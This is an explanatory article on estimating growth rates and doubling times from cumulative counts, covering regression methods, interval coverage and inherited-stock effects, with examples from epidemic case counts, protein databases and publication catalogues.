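# Estimating doubling times from cumulative counts

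## Cumulative counts, growth rates and doubling times

A cumulative count is a running total of everything recorded up to a given date. Database companies keep such totals for scientific papers, astronomers for planets around other stars, and health agencies for confirmed cases of a disease. Biologists can count the entries in the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Security researchers can count those in the CVE List, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The CVE List held over 325,000 records in April 2026, according to *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026).

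When a cumulative count has grown quickly for a while, people ask when it will double. Babylonian clay tablets from about 2000 BCE already include a similar exercise, on how long a loan at interest takes to double. Forecasters today usually fit an exponential curve to the count, convert the curve's growth rate into a doubling time, and count forward by that time to get a date. The arithmetic is simple, but every step involves a choice, and different reasonable choices give different dates.

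### The total and the additions

The stock, N, is the running total of records. The additions, I, are the new records in one period, such as a day, a month or a year. If scientists had published 1,000 papers before a certain year and published 100 more during it, the additions for that year are 100 and the stock at its end is 1,100. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, use this example to explain that their databases list the papers published each year, while their growth analysis uses the stock.

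A cumulative count and its annual additions are easy to confuse because a headline about growth could refer to either. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank* reports that the Protein Data Bank held 173,000 structures at the end of 2020, including 14,058 released that year. The archive would double at 346,000 structures, while annual additions would double at about 28,000 a year. These may happen at very different times, since the total and the additions need not grow at the same rate.

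### Exponential growth and the straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases in each period by a fixed proportion of what is already there. At 10% a year, 100 papers become 110 and then 121. The percentage stays the same while the number of new papers rises, from 10 in the first year to 11 in the next. The general formula is

N(t) = N0 e^(rt)

where N0 is the total at the starting date, t is the time since then, e is a constant of about 2.718, and r is the growth rate. The growth rate here is a continuous one: it gives the proportional increase per unit of time when growth compounds at every instant, and not just once a year.

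Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the curve into something simpler:

ln N(t) = ln N0 + rt

The equation ln N(t) = ln N0 + rt describes a straight line that starts at ln N0 and rises by r per unit of time. This is why forecasters plot growing totals on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 takes up as much room as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart, and the line's slope gives the growth rate. If the line bends, the growth rate is changing.

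The doubling time follows in a few lines. Call it d. It is the wait after which the total is twice what it was, so

N0 e^(r(t+d)) = 2 N0 e^(rt)

Dividing both sides by N0 e^(rt) leaves e^(rd) = 2. Taking logarithms gives rd = ln 2, and therefore

d = ln 2 / r

with ln 2 equal to about 0.693. Both the starting total and the date have dropped out. At a given growth rate, a catalogue takes as long to go from 1,000 records to 2,000 as from a million to two million. The physicist Albert Bartlett made this the centre of a well-known lecture on energy use: as Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, put it, growth by a fixed percentage implies a fixed doubling time, so that something growing at 5% a year doubles in 14 years, quadruples in 28 and so on. The constancy belongs to exponential growth alone. When growth is slower than exponential the doubling time gets longer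 as the total gets bigger, a case worked out for epidemics in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease outbreaks* (2015).

### The continuous rate and the yearly percentage

Most people state growth as a percentage per year, which is not the same as the continuous growth rate r, and the gap can be large. *The doubling time of a disease* (Freiberger, 2023) gives the example of a disease with a continuous growth rate of 0.33 per day. Cases increase by e^0.33 − 1, or 39%, each day and double in 2.1 days. Reading r as a 33% daily increase, and ignoring compounding, would give a doubling time of about three days.

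Write g for the yearly percentage as a decimal. Over one year the total grows by a factor of 1 + g, and also by a factor of e^r, so the two rates convert into each other like this:

r = ln(1 + g) and g = e^r − 1

A catalogue that grows by 12% a year has a continuous growth rate r = ln 1.12 = 0.113, so its doubling time is 0.693 / 0.113, or 6.1 years. The formula ln 2 / ln(1 + g) gives the doubling time directly from the annual growth rate g. Bornmann and colleagues use it for the scientific literature, where growth of 4.10% a year gives a doubling time of 17.3 years.

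For slow growth, the continuous rate and the yearly percentage are nearly the same. A continuous rate of 0.05, for example, is 5.1% a year. This is why the popular rule of 70 works. The rule divides 70 by the yearly percentage, which amounts to rounding 0.693 up to 0.70 and treating the percentage as the continuous rate. At 5% it gives 14 years instead of the exact 14.2. At 12% it gives 5.8 years instead of 6.1, an error of more than three months, and the error gets worse as growth gets faster.

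The World Bank's *Methodologies* fits a line to logarithms as described above, but uses r for the yearly rate and b for the slope, with b = ln(1 + r). A reader who mistakes this r for a continuous rate and divides ln 2 by it will get a doubling time that is too short.

Mixing logarithm bases is another possible error. Mamajek (2016), in *Cumulative Number of Exoplanets Discoveries Versus Time*, fitted a line to the base-10 logarithm of the number of known planets outside the solar system and found a slope of 0.13209 a year. He wrote the doubling time as ln(2)/0.13209 = 2.28 years. The result is right, but the numerator should be log₁₀(2), or 0.301, to match the slope. Using ln(2) would give 5.2 years.

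### From a catalogue to a date

Take an invented catalogue that has grown by exactly 12% a year and held 100,000 records on 1 January 2026.

| 1 January | Total (N) | Additions in the year before (I) | ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 56,743 | | 10.946 |
| 2022 | 63,552 | 6,809 | 11.060 |
| 2023 | 71,178 | 7,626 | 11.173 |
| 2024 | 79,719 | 8,541 | 11.286 |
| 2025 | 89,286 | 9,567 | 11.400 |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 10,714 | 11.513 |

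The additions rise every year, while the last column increases by a constant 0.113. Calculating a doubling date from this table takes five steps.

1. Settle what the count includes and when it begins. Here it is every record since the catalogue opened. A count that ignored everything from before 2021 would have the same additions on a much smaller base, and would double in about half the time. The epidemiologists Asami Anzai and Hiroshi Nishiura think this matters enough that, as Anzai and Nishiura (2022), in *Doubling time of infectious diseases*, recommend, anyone who publishes a doubling time should state the start of the count along with the length of observation.

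2. Choose the fitting window, the stretch of dates whose data go into the fit. The table uses five years. Had the forecaster used only a recent stretch, and had growth in that stretch been 15%, the doubling time would have come out at 5.0 years and the date in December 2030.

3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms. Statisticians call this log-linear regression, and its slope is the estimate of r, in this case 0.113. The choice is one of method. A cruder way uses just two totals, dividing the time between them by ln(N2/N1) and multiplying by ln 2. On the invented catalogue both ways give 6.1 years, because every point lies exactly on the line. Real totals wobble, and Anzai and Nishiura warn that picking two dates is arbitrary and can bias the estimate while the numbers are small.

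4. Convert the slope into a doubling time: ln 2 / 0.113 = 6.1 years. A forecaster who uses the rule of 70 instead has already moved the date from February 2032 to about the start of November 2031.

5. Add the doubling time to the base date, the day from which the forecast starts. Counting 6.1 years from 1 January 2026 gives early 2032, when the catalogue should reach 200,000 records. With real data there is one more decision here, because the recorded total on the base date will rarely sit exactly on the fitted line. If the line passes 2% below it, starting from the line puts the 200,000th record about two months later.

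Of these, the estimate of the growth rate can usually change the result the most. At 11% a year the invented catalogue doubles in August 2032, and at 13% it doubles in September 2031, nearly a year earlier. Even rounding the rate can make a difference. The Protein Data Bank added 14,058 structures in 2020 to roughly 159,000, which is growth of 8.8%, but the biologists describing the archive give its growth as about 10% a year. The doubling time is 8.2 years at 8.8% and 7.3 years at 10%.

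Published estimates of Covid-19 doubling times have used different fitting windows, each for sensible reasons. In SAS's *Estimates of doubling time for exponential growth* (2020), the statistician Rick Wicklin fitted the cumulative cases of four countries in March 2020. He advised against using the whole curve, because stay-at-home orders were bending it, and used the last five days. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* fitted two weeks of data, also to capture the exponential phase before restrictions ended it, and excluded totals below 100 because chance can have a large effect when cases are few.

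The method can be applied to almost any dated positive quantity, not only to catalogues. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applied the third and fourth steps to 298 series about AI, kept the 158 that passed its tests of fit, and printed twelve of them. The twelve doubling times range from 3.3 to 37 months, over windows of about two to almost fourteen years. Some of the series are stocks, such as the Nvidia computing power installed worldwide, and others are additions, such as the new industrial robots that China installs each year. The formula is the same for both, so the reader has to check whether the stock or the additions are doubling.

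### Describing the past and dating the future

A doubling time that describes past growth can be read from the cumulative counts without fitting a curve. *COVID-19 case doubling time associated with non-pharmaceutical interventions and vaccination* takes each country's total on each day and counts the days until it had doubled. Its US series stops at 14 December 2020 because the next day's total, 16,837,160 cases, had not doubled by 13 June 2021, when the data ended. Sarkar's *Doubling times of COVID-19 cases* kept a running comparison of the same kind to see whether social distancing was slowing the spread in one country more than in another.

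Using a doubling time to predict when a total will next double is much bolder than using it to describe past growth. Luke Anderson-Trocmé and Sahir Bhatnagar did both in a 2020 article for the statistics magazine *Significance*. They used doubling times to compare periods of fast and slow spread in eight countries with each government's restrictions. They also made a prediction for the United States, which had over 2.5 million confirmed cases on 1 July. Its total was doubling about once a month, so the country was "on track" for 5 million by the beginning of August.

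A doubling time assumes that growth will continue at the same rate only when it is used to project future growth. The invented catalogue grew by 12% a year from 2021 to 2026, and that would stay true if the curators closed it tomorrow. The doubling projected for early 2032, however, would not happen. Bornmann and colleagues found a single constant rate unrealistic for the scientific literature since the seventeenth century, with several periods of different growth fitting much better. Their doubling time of 17.3 years is still a fair average for the whole period, but it doesn't show that the next doubling will take as long. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) is harsher, calling it "both meaningless and misleading" to project any growth that is not exponential by its doubling time.

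Assuming a constant doubling time can work for short forecasts, because a slightly bent curve and a straight one on a log scale end up in nearly the same place. The assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead the forecast goes. Wicklin defined the doubling time as the time a total takes to double "assuming nothing changes", and his estimates for March 2020 were about 3.3 days for the United States and 9 for Italy. For South Korea, where the outbreak had slowed, the same calculation gave 67 days. He reported that figure but left the country off his chart of projected doublings because the assumption was "surely not valid" over so long a period.

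## Fitting a growth rate to a cumulative count

One way to estimate the growth rate of a running total is to fit a straight line to its logarithms. Epidemiologists, who often need a growth rate within weeks of a new outbreak, use several others. The methods differ in how they model noise in the data.

*Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) distinguishes observation error from process error. Observation error arises in recording, as when a clinic misses cases or a clerk mistypes a number. Process error is chance variation in the growth itself, as when one infected person happens to attend a large wedding. Observation errors in different weeks can be unrelated, but process errors carry over, because extra infections this week lead to extra infections next week. Catalogues also have both kinds of error. A typing error affects one month's figures,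 while a new laboratory may deposit records for years.

### Estimates from the running total

The quickest estimate uses just two totals, N1 at time t1 and N2 at time t2, as the previous section did with the invented catalogue:

r = ln(N2/N1) / (t2 − t1)

d = (t2 − t1) ln 2 / ln(N2/N1)

The formula does not model errors or give an interval, and any error in either total affects the estimate of r. If the last total is 2% too high, r is too high by 0.02 divided by the gap in years, which is 0.004 over five years but 0.02 over one. Tian, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Intervention and Containment of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, still used short gaps to track changes in the growth rate of Covid-19 outbreaks. They chose the gap to smooth over irregular testing and reporting.

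Another method takes the ratio of each total to the one before and averages the ratios. It appears to use all the data, but it hardly does. If a forecaster averages the logarithms of the ratios over n totals, everything between the ends cancels:

[ln(N2/N1) + ln(N3/N2) + … + ln(Nn/Nn−1)] / (n − 1) = ln(Nn/N1) / (n − 1)

This is the two-point formula again. Averaging the ratios themselves gives almost the same result as long as each ratio is close to 1.

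Log-linear regression does use every total. It picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points as small as possible. The slope of that line is

r = (mean of t ln N − mean of t × mean of ln N) / (mean of t² − square of the mean of t)

As Ma points out, least squares chooses a curve without assuming an error distribution, but it gives every point the same weight and ignores the order of the points. To get a confidence interval, statisticians also assume that the errors in ln N are independent, normally distributed and equally large throughout. Equal errors in ln N are equal percentage errors in the total.

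A forecaster can also skip the logarithms and fit N0 e^(rt) directly to the totals by least squares. This assumes that errors are equally large in absolute terms, so an error of 50 records matters as much when the total is 500 as when it is 50,000. The latest and largest totals dominate the fit. Ma fitted weekly new cases from one simulated epidemic both ways and got different growth rates.

Whether a regression line estimates growth more accurately than the two end points depends on the errors. With 24 monthly totals and independent errors in ln N, the variance of the regression slope is less than a quarter of that of the two-point estimate, because the regression averages over the errors. If the totals are recorded perfectly but the monthly change in ln N varies independently around a constant mean, the two-point estimate has about 13% less variance than the regression slope. It uses the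 sum of the monthly changes, which already contains all the information about that mean.

### Estimates from the additions

When a total grows exponentially from its very first record, the additions do too. The additions in the period ending at t are

I(t) = N(t) − N(t − 1) = N(t) (1 − e^(−r))

so they are always the same share of the total, and a line through their logarithms has the same slope r. Log-linear regression on the additions carries the same assumptions as before, now applied to I: independent errors of equal percentage size. The assumption of equal size is poor when counts are small, since chance moves a count of 4 by a larger percentage than a count of 4,000. A month with no additions at all has no logarithm. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, got round this by adding one to every weekly count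 when they measured the trend in Ebola cases.

The growth rate r can also be estimated by plotting each day's additions against that day's total. If the additions are always a share 1 − e^(−r) of the total, the points lie on a straight line through the origin, and r can be calculated from its slope. Tian and colleagues took this method from a study of dengue fever in Brazil and applied it to the early Covid-19 outbreaks. They estimated r at 0.33 a day for the United States, a doubling time of 2.1 days, and 0.093 a day for Japan, a doubling time of 7.4 days. R², the share of the variation that the line explained, ranged from 0.66 in the Chinese province of Henan to 0.99 in Iran. They kept the analysis out of their main text because of its "many technical issues". One difficulty is that each day's additions are part of that day's total, so a chance error in the additions also affects the total.

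Poisson regression avoids logarithms of the data altogether. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, and its variance equals its mean. The forecaster supposes that the additions in period i are a Poisson draw with mean μi = c e^(r ti), and looks for the c and r under which the observed counts are most probable. That means maximising

sum of (−μi + Ii ln μi)

which a computer does numerically. Zeros cause no trouble, and small counts get the weight they deserve.

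Poisson regression usually underestimates the noise. For a mean of 10,000 additions a month, the Poisson distribution gives a standard deviation of 100, or 1%, and few real catalogues are that steady. Negative binomial regression adds a parameter k and sets the variance to μ + kμ², where μ is the mean. With k = 0.04, the standard deviation at a mean of 10,000 is about 2,000, or 20%. King and colleagues estimated k from weekly Ebola cases in 2014 and found about 0.04 in Sierra Leone and 0.37 in Guinea, which give standard deviations of about 20% and 61% of the mean when case numbers are high. Both regressions assume that the additions scatter independently around a smooth curve.

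If the noise is in the process instead, each period's additions set the level for the next. Ma's version of this has the additions in period i follow a Poisson distribution with mean e^r times the additions in period i − 1. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives a formula that needs no computer:

e^r = (I2 + I3 + … + In) / (I1 + I2 + … + In−1)

Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, tested this ratio of sums alongside three of the methods above. The two sums share every term except the first and the last, so the estimate is 1 plus (In − I1) divided by the denominator. One unusual final day can therefore distort the estimate.

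### An exponential with an offset

Baldé, Baldé and Ndiaye (2020), in *Impact studies of nationwide measures COVID-19 anti-pandemic*, fitted a different curve to the total number of Covid-19 cases in Senegal:

N(t) = b e^(ct) − a

Here N + a grows exponentially, and N itself does not quite. The curve reaches zero at t = (ln a − ln b)/c, which gives the forecaster an estimated starting date, something a plain exponential never has. For 2 to 31 March 2020 the fit gave a = 13.9, b = 9.6 and c = 0.100 a day. Dividing ln 2 by c gives 6.9 days, but that is the doubling time of the total plus 14. To find the doubling time of the total itself, set N(t + d) = 2N(t), which leads to

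e^(cd) = 2 − (a/b) e^(−ct)

At the end of March this gives 6.6 days. The difference shrinks as the total outgrows the offset.

Baldé and colleagues fitted the totals by least squares without taking logarithms, which assumes independent errors of equal absolute size. The extra parameter makes the curve more flexible. A steep early rise can be fitted with either a large offset or a fast growth rate, and a series may be too short to distinguish the two. When they extended the data to 25 April, a rose to 99.9 and c fell to 0.037. The estimated start was then a few days after the first date in their data.

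### Why a running total looks so certain

The invented catalogue added 10,714 records in 2025. If it had added a fifth more, 12,857, the last point on a logarithmic chart of the additions would be 0.18 higher, a jump anyone would notice. The total would be 102,143 instead of 100,000, and its natural logarithm would rise by only 0.02. A cumulative curve looks so smooth because an unusual year of additions barely changes the total.

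The extra 2,143 records don't go away, though. They are in the total for 2026, for 2027 and for every year after that, and they push all those points up together. Write the total as

Nt = N0 + I1 + I2 + … + It

and suppose that the additions vary independently around their expected values. The variance of a total is then the sum of the variances of the additions in it. For an earlier date s and a later date t, everything random in Ns is also in Nt, and the additions after s are independent of it. So

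Cov(Ns, Nt) = Var(Ns)

and the correlation between the two totals is the square root of Var(Ns)/Var(Nt). If every month's additions have the same variance, the totals after 20 and 21 months have a correlation of 0.98, and even those after 10 and 20 months have a correlation of 0.71. Regression on the total takes all these correlations to be zero.

King and colleagues make the same argument about recording errors. They add that if the errors in successive totals were independent, a reported running total could fall from one week to the next, which is impossible for a count that only accumulates.

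The confidence interval from ordinary regression can be far too narrow. Suppose again that the monthly change in ln N varies independently, with variance σ², around a constant growth rate. For a long series of n totals, the variance of the fitted slope is about 6σ²/(5n). The variance that ordinary regression reports, calculated from the small gaps between the points and the line, averages about 4σ²/(5n²). The true variance is about 3n/2 times the reported one. With two years of monthly totals, the true standard error is nearly six times the reported one, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true growth rate only about a quarter of the time. Switching to weekly totals over the same two years makes the mismatch worse, because it adds hardly any information about the growth rate but roughly halves the reported standard error.

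A close fit also doesn't show that the growth is exponential. Another invented catalogue has 50,000 records at the start of 2021 and gains exactly 10,000 every year, reaching 100,000 at the start of 2026. Its growth is linear, but a line through the logarithms of its six totals has an R² of 0.99. The line's slope is 0.138, which gives a doubling time of 5.0 years, with a usual 95% interval of 4.4 to 5.9 years. At 10,000 records a year, the next doubling will take ten years.

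### How often the intervals contain the truth

The most direct test is to simulate outbreaks with a known answer, fit them, and count how often the interval contains it. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015), the published version of the Ebola study, reports such a test. The team used a random model of disease spread, in a population the size of Guinea's, to simulate 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise. They fitted the matching model without randomness to each outbreak, once using weekly cases and once using cumulative cases. They estimated the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects in a population with no immunity, rather than r. In this model the reproduction number fixes the early growth rate, so a problem in estimating one also affects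 the other.

Estimates from both weekly and cumulative cases varied a good deal around the true value but showed little sign of bias. King and colleagues computed 99% confidence intervals for both. Those from cumulative cases were far narrower than those from weekly cases and contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The fits to cumulative data also greatly underestimated the noise in the reporting, because a smooth curve can be explained with little noise. Any one of these fits would have looked good to a forecaster, with a curve passing close to the points and a narrow interval around the estimate. In an appendix to the preprint, the team repeated the exercise with ordinary least squares, the method most forecasters would use, and coverage was again far below 99%.

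The same thing happens with real data, where the true values are unknown but the noise estimates can be compared. For Sierra Leone, a model without randomness in the spread gave k = 0.04 from weekly cases and 0.0011 from cumulative cases. For Liberia, the estimated reproduction number was nearly the same, 1.9 from weekly cases and 2.0 from cumulative cases, but the 95% interval narrowed from 1.7–2.2 to 1.9–2.1.

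*Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates* (Ma, Dushoff and colleagues, 2014) had already found low coverage for cumulative deaths. Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 epidemics with a true growth rate of 0.12 a day, in which 2% of those infected died, and fitted four curves to the deaths: the exponential and three that level off as the epidemic runs its course. When fitted to daily deaths up to about the peak, the best two curves gave 95% intervals that contained the true rate 88% and 84% of the time. With cumulative deaths, coverage was much lower for all four curves. They wrote that this was presumably due to the strong correlation between points on the same cumulative curve, which is consistent with the algebra above.

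Their results also show that switching to additions isn't enough to give reliable intervals. When the simulated epidemics had perfect reporting, coverage was poor for every curve even with daily cases, although the estimates centred on the true rate. Coverage was much better when only 2% of cases were reported, and very close to 95% for one curve, because patchy reporting adds independent noise, which is the only kind the fits allowed for. With perfect reporting, all the noise comes from the spread of the disease and carries over from day to day. In Ma's later notes, 400 simulated epidemics gave coverage of only 43% and 65% for two levelling-off curves, again because the fits treated process error as observation error.

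A growing catalogue is probably closer to the case of perfect reporting, because the number of entries in a database is known. The rate at which new entries arrive varies, and many of the causes, such as a new instrument or a change in funding, last for more than a month.

### Where a fit to the total does well

However, in one test, regression on the cumulative count did as well as any other method. Britton and Scalia Tomba simulated 1,000 outbreaks resembling the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, with a true growth rate of 0.0387 a day, which gives a doubling time of 17.9 days. They ran each outbreak until it reached 4,500 reported cases, estimated r from the last six weeks of data by four methods, and then continued the simulation for six more weeks to check the forecast.

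| Method | Mean estimate of r | Standard deviation | Shortest and longest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear regression on the total | 0.0389 | 0.0022 | 15.1 and 21.2 |
| Log-linear regression on daily additions | 0.0391 | 0.0023 | 15.1 and 22.2 |
| Mean ratio of successive totals | 0.0389 | 0.0022 | 15.1 and 20.9 |
| Ratio of sums of additions | 0.0390 | 0.0041 | 13.4 and 24.9 |

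All four means are within 1% of the truth. The ratio of sums has nearly twice the spread of the others, mostly because of random variation in the final day's count. An outbreak at 4,500 cases was adding about 170 a day, and this daily count varies by about 13 by chance. Dividing 13 by the roughly 3,600 cases of the preceding six weeks gives a shift of about 0.0035 in the estimated rate.

To forecast, Britton and Scalia Tomba multiplied the last total by e^(42r), where r was the estimated growth rate. The true multiple is 5.08, more than two doublings. With log-linear regression on the total, 95% of the forecasts fell between 13% below the actual figure and 18% above it, and on average they were 1% too high. They saw a slight advantage for this method over the other three. A more elaborate method, which calculates new infections from the recent number of cases and the typical time between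 one infection and the next, did a little better, with a range of −10% to +12%, even though its average estimate of the reproduction number was 1.57 and the true value was 1.7.

This result doesn't contradict King and colleagues, who also found little bias in estimates from cumulative data. Britton and Scalia Tomba measured the method's precision by applying it to 1,000 outbreaks and looking at the spread of the estimates. They did not check whether the interval that the regression gives for a single outbreak matches that spread. King and colleagues did, and found the interval far too narrow. A forecaster has only one outbreak to work with and so can't compare the interval with the spread, which means the growth rate may well be sound while the reported interval is wrong.

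The simulated conditions also favoured the method. Britton and Scalia Tomba kept the growth rate constant, with no control measures, no change in behaviour and no shortage of people left to infect. They counted every case when symptoms appeared, discarded outbreaks that died out, and fitted only the last six weeks, by the start of which each outbreak already had about 900 cases. Chance has its largest effect before that. The first 100 cases took 102 days on average with a standard deviation of 28 days, while the next 4,400 took 98 days with a standard deviation of only 10. The range of −13% to +18% is therefore close to the best one could expect from a straight line over two doublings. The growth rate of a real outbreak or catalogue can also change, which the test did not allow for.

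### Getting the interval right

The simplest solution is to fit the additions in each period instead of the cumulative total. King and colleagues say modellers should fit raw data wherever possible and "never" data accumulated over time. The table above suggests that this loses almost no accuracy. Negative binomial regression is a better default than Poisson for a catalogue of any size, because it estimates the noise from the data. Ma recommends it as a rough substitute when process error is present but too hard to model. It widens the intervals but still leaves out the carry-over from one period to the next.

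Modelling that carry-over is the more thorough remedy. King and colleagues did so for the Ebola outbreak, using a model in which infections occur at random, and argued that this is no longer difficult or slow. About a year earlier, Ma and colleagues were much more doubtful because methods that separate process error from observation error are "extremely data-hungry" and suit diseases with decades of records. King and colleagues used only 17 weekly counts for Sierra Leone, but they had to fix almost everything else in advance, including the incubation period, the infectious period and the share of cases reported. Their model captured uncertainty considerably better. The intervals for the reproduction number became somewhat wider, and the range of forecast cases became much wider because random variation in growth accumulated over the weeks ahead.

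For a catalogue, a much simpler version is to average the monthly changes in ln N to get r, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of their number to get the standard error. If 24 monthly changes average 0.0094 (12% growth a year) with a standard deviation of 0.003, the standard error is 0.0006 and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 5.4 to 7.1 years. A log-linear regression on the same totals would typically give about 6.0 to 6.3 years. The simpler version assumes that monthly changes are independent. If high-growth months tend to follow one another, even 5.4 to 7.1 years is too narrow.

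A bootstrap can handle more complicated cases. The forecaster simulates many histories from the fitted model, estimates the growth rate from each one, and uses the spread of the estimates as the interval. Ma and colleagues mention that some researchers did this for cumulative data. The simulation has to generate random additions and then sum them, so that each total includes all earlier additions. Scattering random errors around the fitted cumulative curve, or reshuffling its residuals, would make the errors independent again and reproduce the narrow interval. Simulated additions that vary independently still miss any carry-over from one month to the next in the real ones. Resampling whole stretches of consecutive months from the record is one way to preserve it.

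Any of these models can still be wrong, which may show in the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. In the catalogue that grew by exactly 10,000 records a year, the first and last totals lie below the fitted line and the four in between lie above it. This arch is a sign that the growth rate is falling, and it is easy to see despite the R² of 0.99. Fits to a cumulative count will show some long runs above or below the line even when growth really is exponential, because the errors in successive totals are correlated, so it is safer to check the residuals from a fit to the additions.

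King and colleagues also compared the data with 500 simulations from their fitted model, checking how closely each week's cases followed the previous week's. In Guinea, in Liberia and in the three countries combined, the real series was smoother from week to week than nearly all of the simulated ones, a sign that the model misrepresented how the disease spread. The fit for Sierra Leone passed this check but looked less convincing under stricter ones, including the correlation between weeks after removing the exponential trend.

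## Additions, total stock and the date counting began

Fitting the additions, as King and colleagues recommend, gives the growth rate of the additions, r. The total's doubling time is ln 2 / r only if the total has grown exponentially since its first record. Many catalogues haven't grown that way. Some started with a large stock of older records, others started empty, and the additions may have sped up or slowed down since.

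### The stock when additions grow steadily

Suppose that on the base date a catalogue holds N0 records and takes in new ones at a rate of I0 a year, and that this rate grows at r. After s years the rate is I0 e^(rs). Summing everything that arrives between the base date and a later time t gives

N(t) = N0 + (integral from 0 to t of I0 e^(rs) ds) = N0 + (I0/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

Regrouping the terms makes the shape of the curve easier to see:

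N(t) = (I0/r) e^(rt) + (N0 − I0/r)

This is an exponential plus a constant, the same kind of curve that Baldé and colleagues fitted to Senegal's Covid-19 cases. I0/r is the number of records the catalogue would hold if its additions had always grown at r, so the constant N0 − I0/r is the actual stock minus that number. If the constant is zero, the stock grows at exactly r. It is negative for a catalogue that left out everything before its opening day, and positive for one that inherited more than I0/r records.

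The stock's own growth rate is I/N, since in a short time the catalogue gains I records for each unit of time on a base of N. Dividing I0 e^(rt) by the formula for N(t) gives

I/N = r / (1 + (rN0/I0 − 1) e^(−rt))

As t increases, e^(−rt) shrinks towards zero and I/N approaches r. I/N falls towards r if the stock started below I0/r and rises if it started above.

To find the time until the stock doubles, call that time T and set the records added by then equal to the records already there:

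(I/r)(e^(rT) − 1) = N

T = (1/r) ln(1 + rN/I)

Here N is the current total number of records and I is the number now added each year. If additions stay constant, the total doubles in N/I years, the time it takes to add another N records.

A catalogue with 300,000 records on 1 January 2026, additions of 40,000 a year and r = 0.15 has rN/I = 1.125. Its doubling time is therefore T = ln(2.125)/0.15 = 5.0 years, which puts the doubling in January 2031. The shortcut ln 2 / r gives 4.6 years, or August 2030. This is too early because the stock is growing at only 40,000/300,000, or 13.3% a year, and its growth rate rises gradually towards 15%. If additions stayed at 40,000 a year, the doubling would take 7.5 years. Assuming that the stock keeps growing at its current rate gives 0.693/0.133 = 5.2 years, two months too late. Later doublings would take 4.8 and then 4.7 years, approaching 4.6.

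The formula also depends less on r than the shortcut does. As r rises from 0.10 to 0.20, ln 2 / r falls from 6.9 years to 3.5, while T falls only from 5.6 to 4.6. The size of the stock and the current additions largely determine T, and a forecaster usually knows both far better than r.

In the formula, I is the rate of additions on the base date, which is higher than the figure for the last full year when additions are growing. If the catalogue added 40,000 records during 2025, its rate at the end of the year was about 43,100 a year. Using that rate instead of 40,000 shortens the doubling time by three months, to 4.8 years.

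When additions are shrinking, r is negative and all future additions sum to I divided by the size of r. The formula still works if that sum is larger than the current stock. If additions to the same catalogue fell at 15% a year, it would gain only another 267,000 records and would never double.

### A count that starts from zero

If a catalogue starts empty and adds I records every year, it holds N = I × t records after t years. The time to its next doubling, N/I, is therefore t years, the same as the catalogue's age. After one year it will take another year to double, and after ten years it will take another ten. Growth looks fast when the catalogue is new and slows as it ages, even though the number of records added each year stays the same.

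Growing additions weaken the effect but don't remove it. For a catalogue that opened empty t years ago, with additions growing at r ever since, the formula becomes

T = (1/r) ln(2 − e^(−rt))

| Age of the catalogue (years) | Years to next doubling, constant additions | Additions growing at 5% | Additions growing at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
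| 20 | 20.0 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Long run | no limit | 13.9 | 4.6 |

At one year old, the three catalogues are practically indistinguishable, and their running totals contain almost no information about how differently their additions will change later. The stock's growth rate at age t is r / (1 − e^(−rt)), which falls to within 5% of r once rt is a little above 3. That takes 20 years when r is 15% and 61 years when r is 5%.

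Stereology is a set of methods for estimating three-dimensional structure from flat slices of tissue. *Global Trends in Application of Stereology as a Quantitative Tool* retrieved 5,732 publications from 1966 to 2016. It calculated a doubling time for each year from that year's cumulative total and the one before, and got 1.00 year for 1967 and 20.56 years for 2016. Half of the papers came from the last twelve years, and the busiest year was 2012, with 303, so the longer doubling time does not mean that the field had been losing momentum for half a century. The 1967 figure means only that the search found as many papers from that year as from 1966. The 2016 figure is more informative because it implies about 190 new papers that year, well below the peak.

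A large inherited stock biases the estimate the other way. Suppose a new catalogue opens by importing 300,000 old records, then adds new ones at an initial rate of 10,000 a year, with r = 0.15. Its total grows at 3.3% a year at first, and a line fitted to the first few months would give a doubling time of about 21 years. The total actually doubles in 11.4 years, because the additions keep growing and the old records become a smaller share of the total.

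Comparing N with I/r shows whether ln 2 / r will put a catalogue's doubling date too early or too late. The catalogue with 300,000 records and 40,000 additions has an I/r of about 267,000, so its stock is a little larger than its current growth would explain, and ln 2 / r gives a date that is a little too early. When N is far below I/r, ln 2 / r gives a date that is too late, but a fit to the recent totals will give one that is too early.

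### Restarted counts in an epidemic

Epidemics come in waves, and during Covid-19 many analysts used only the most recent weeks of cases. Anzai and Nishiura tested what happens when the cumulative count restarts at the beginning of those weeks. They simulated 60 days of an epidemic whose daily infections grew at r = 0.1 a day, a true doubling time of 6.9 days. Then they dropped the infections before the latest 7, 14 or 21 days, counted up from there and fitted an exponential to the new total.

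| Start of the count | Infections growing at 0.1 a day | Infections shrinking at 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days back | 1.8 days | 2.0 days |
| 14 days back | 2.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 21 days back | 3.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Day 0 | 4.9 days | 9.9 days |

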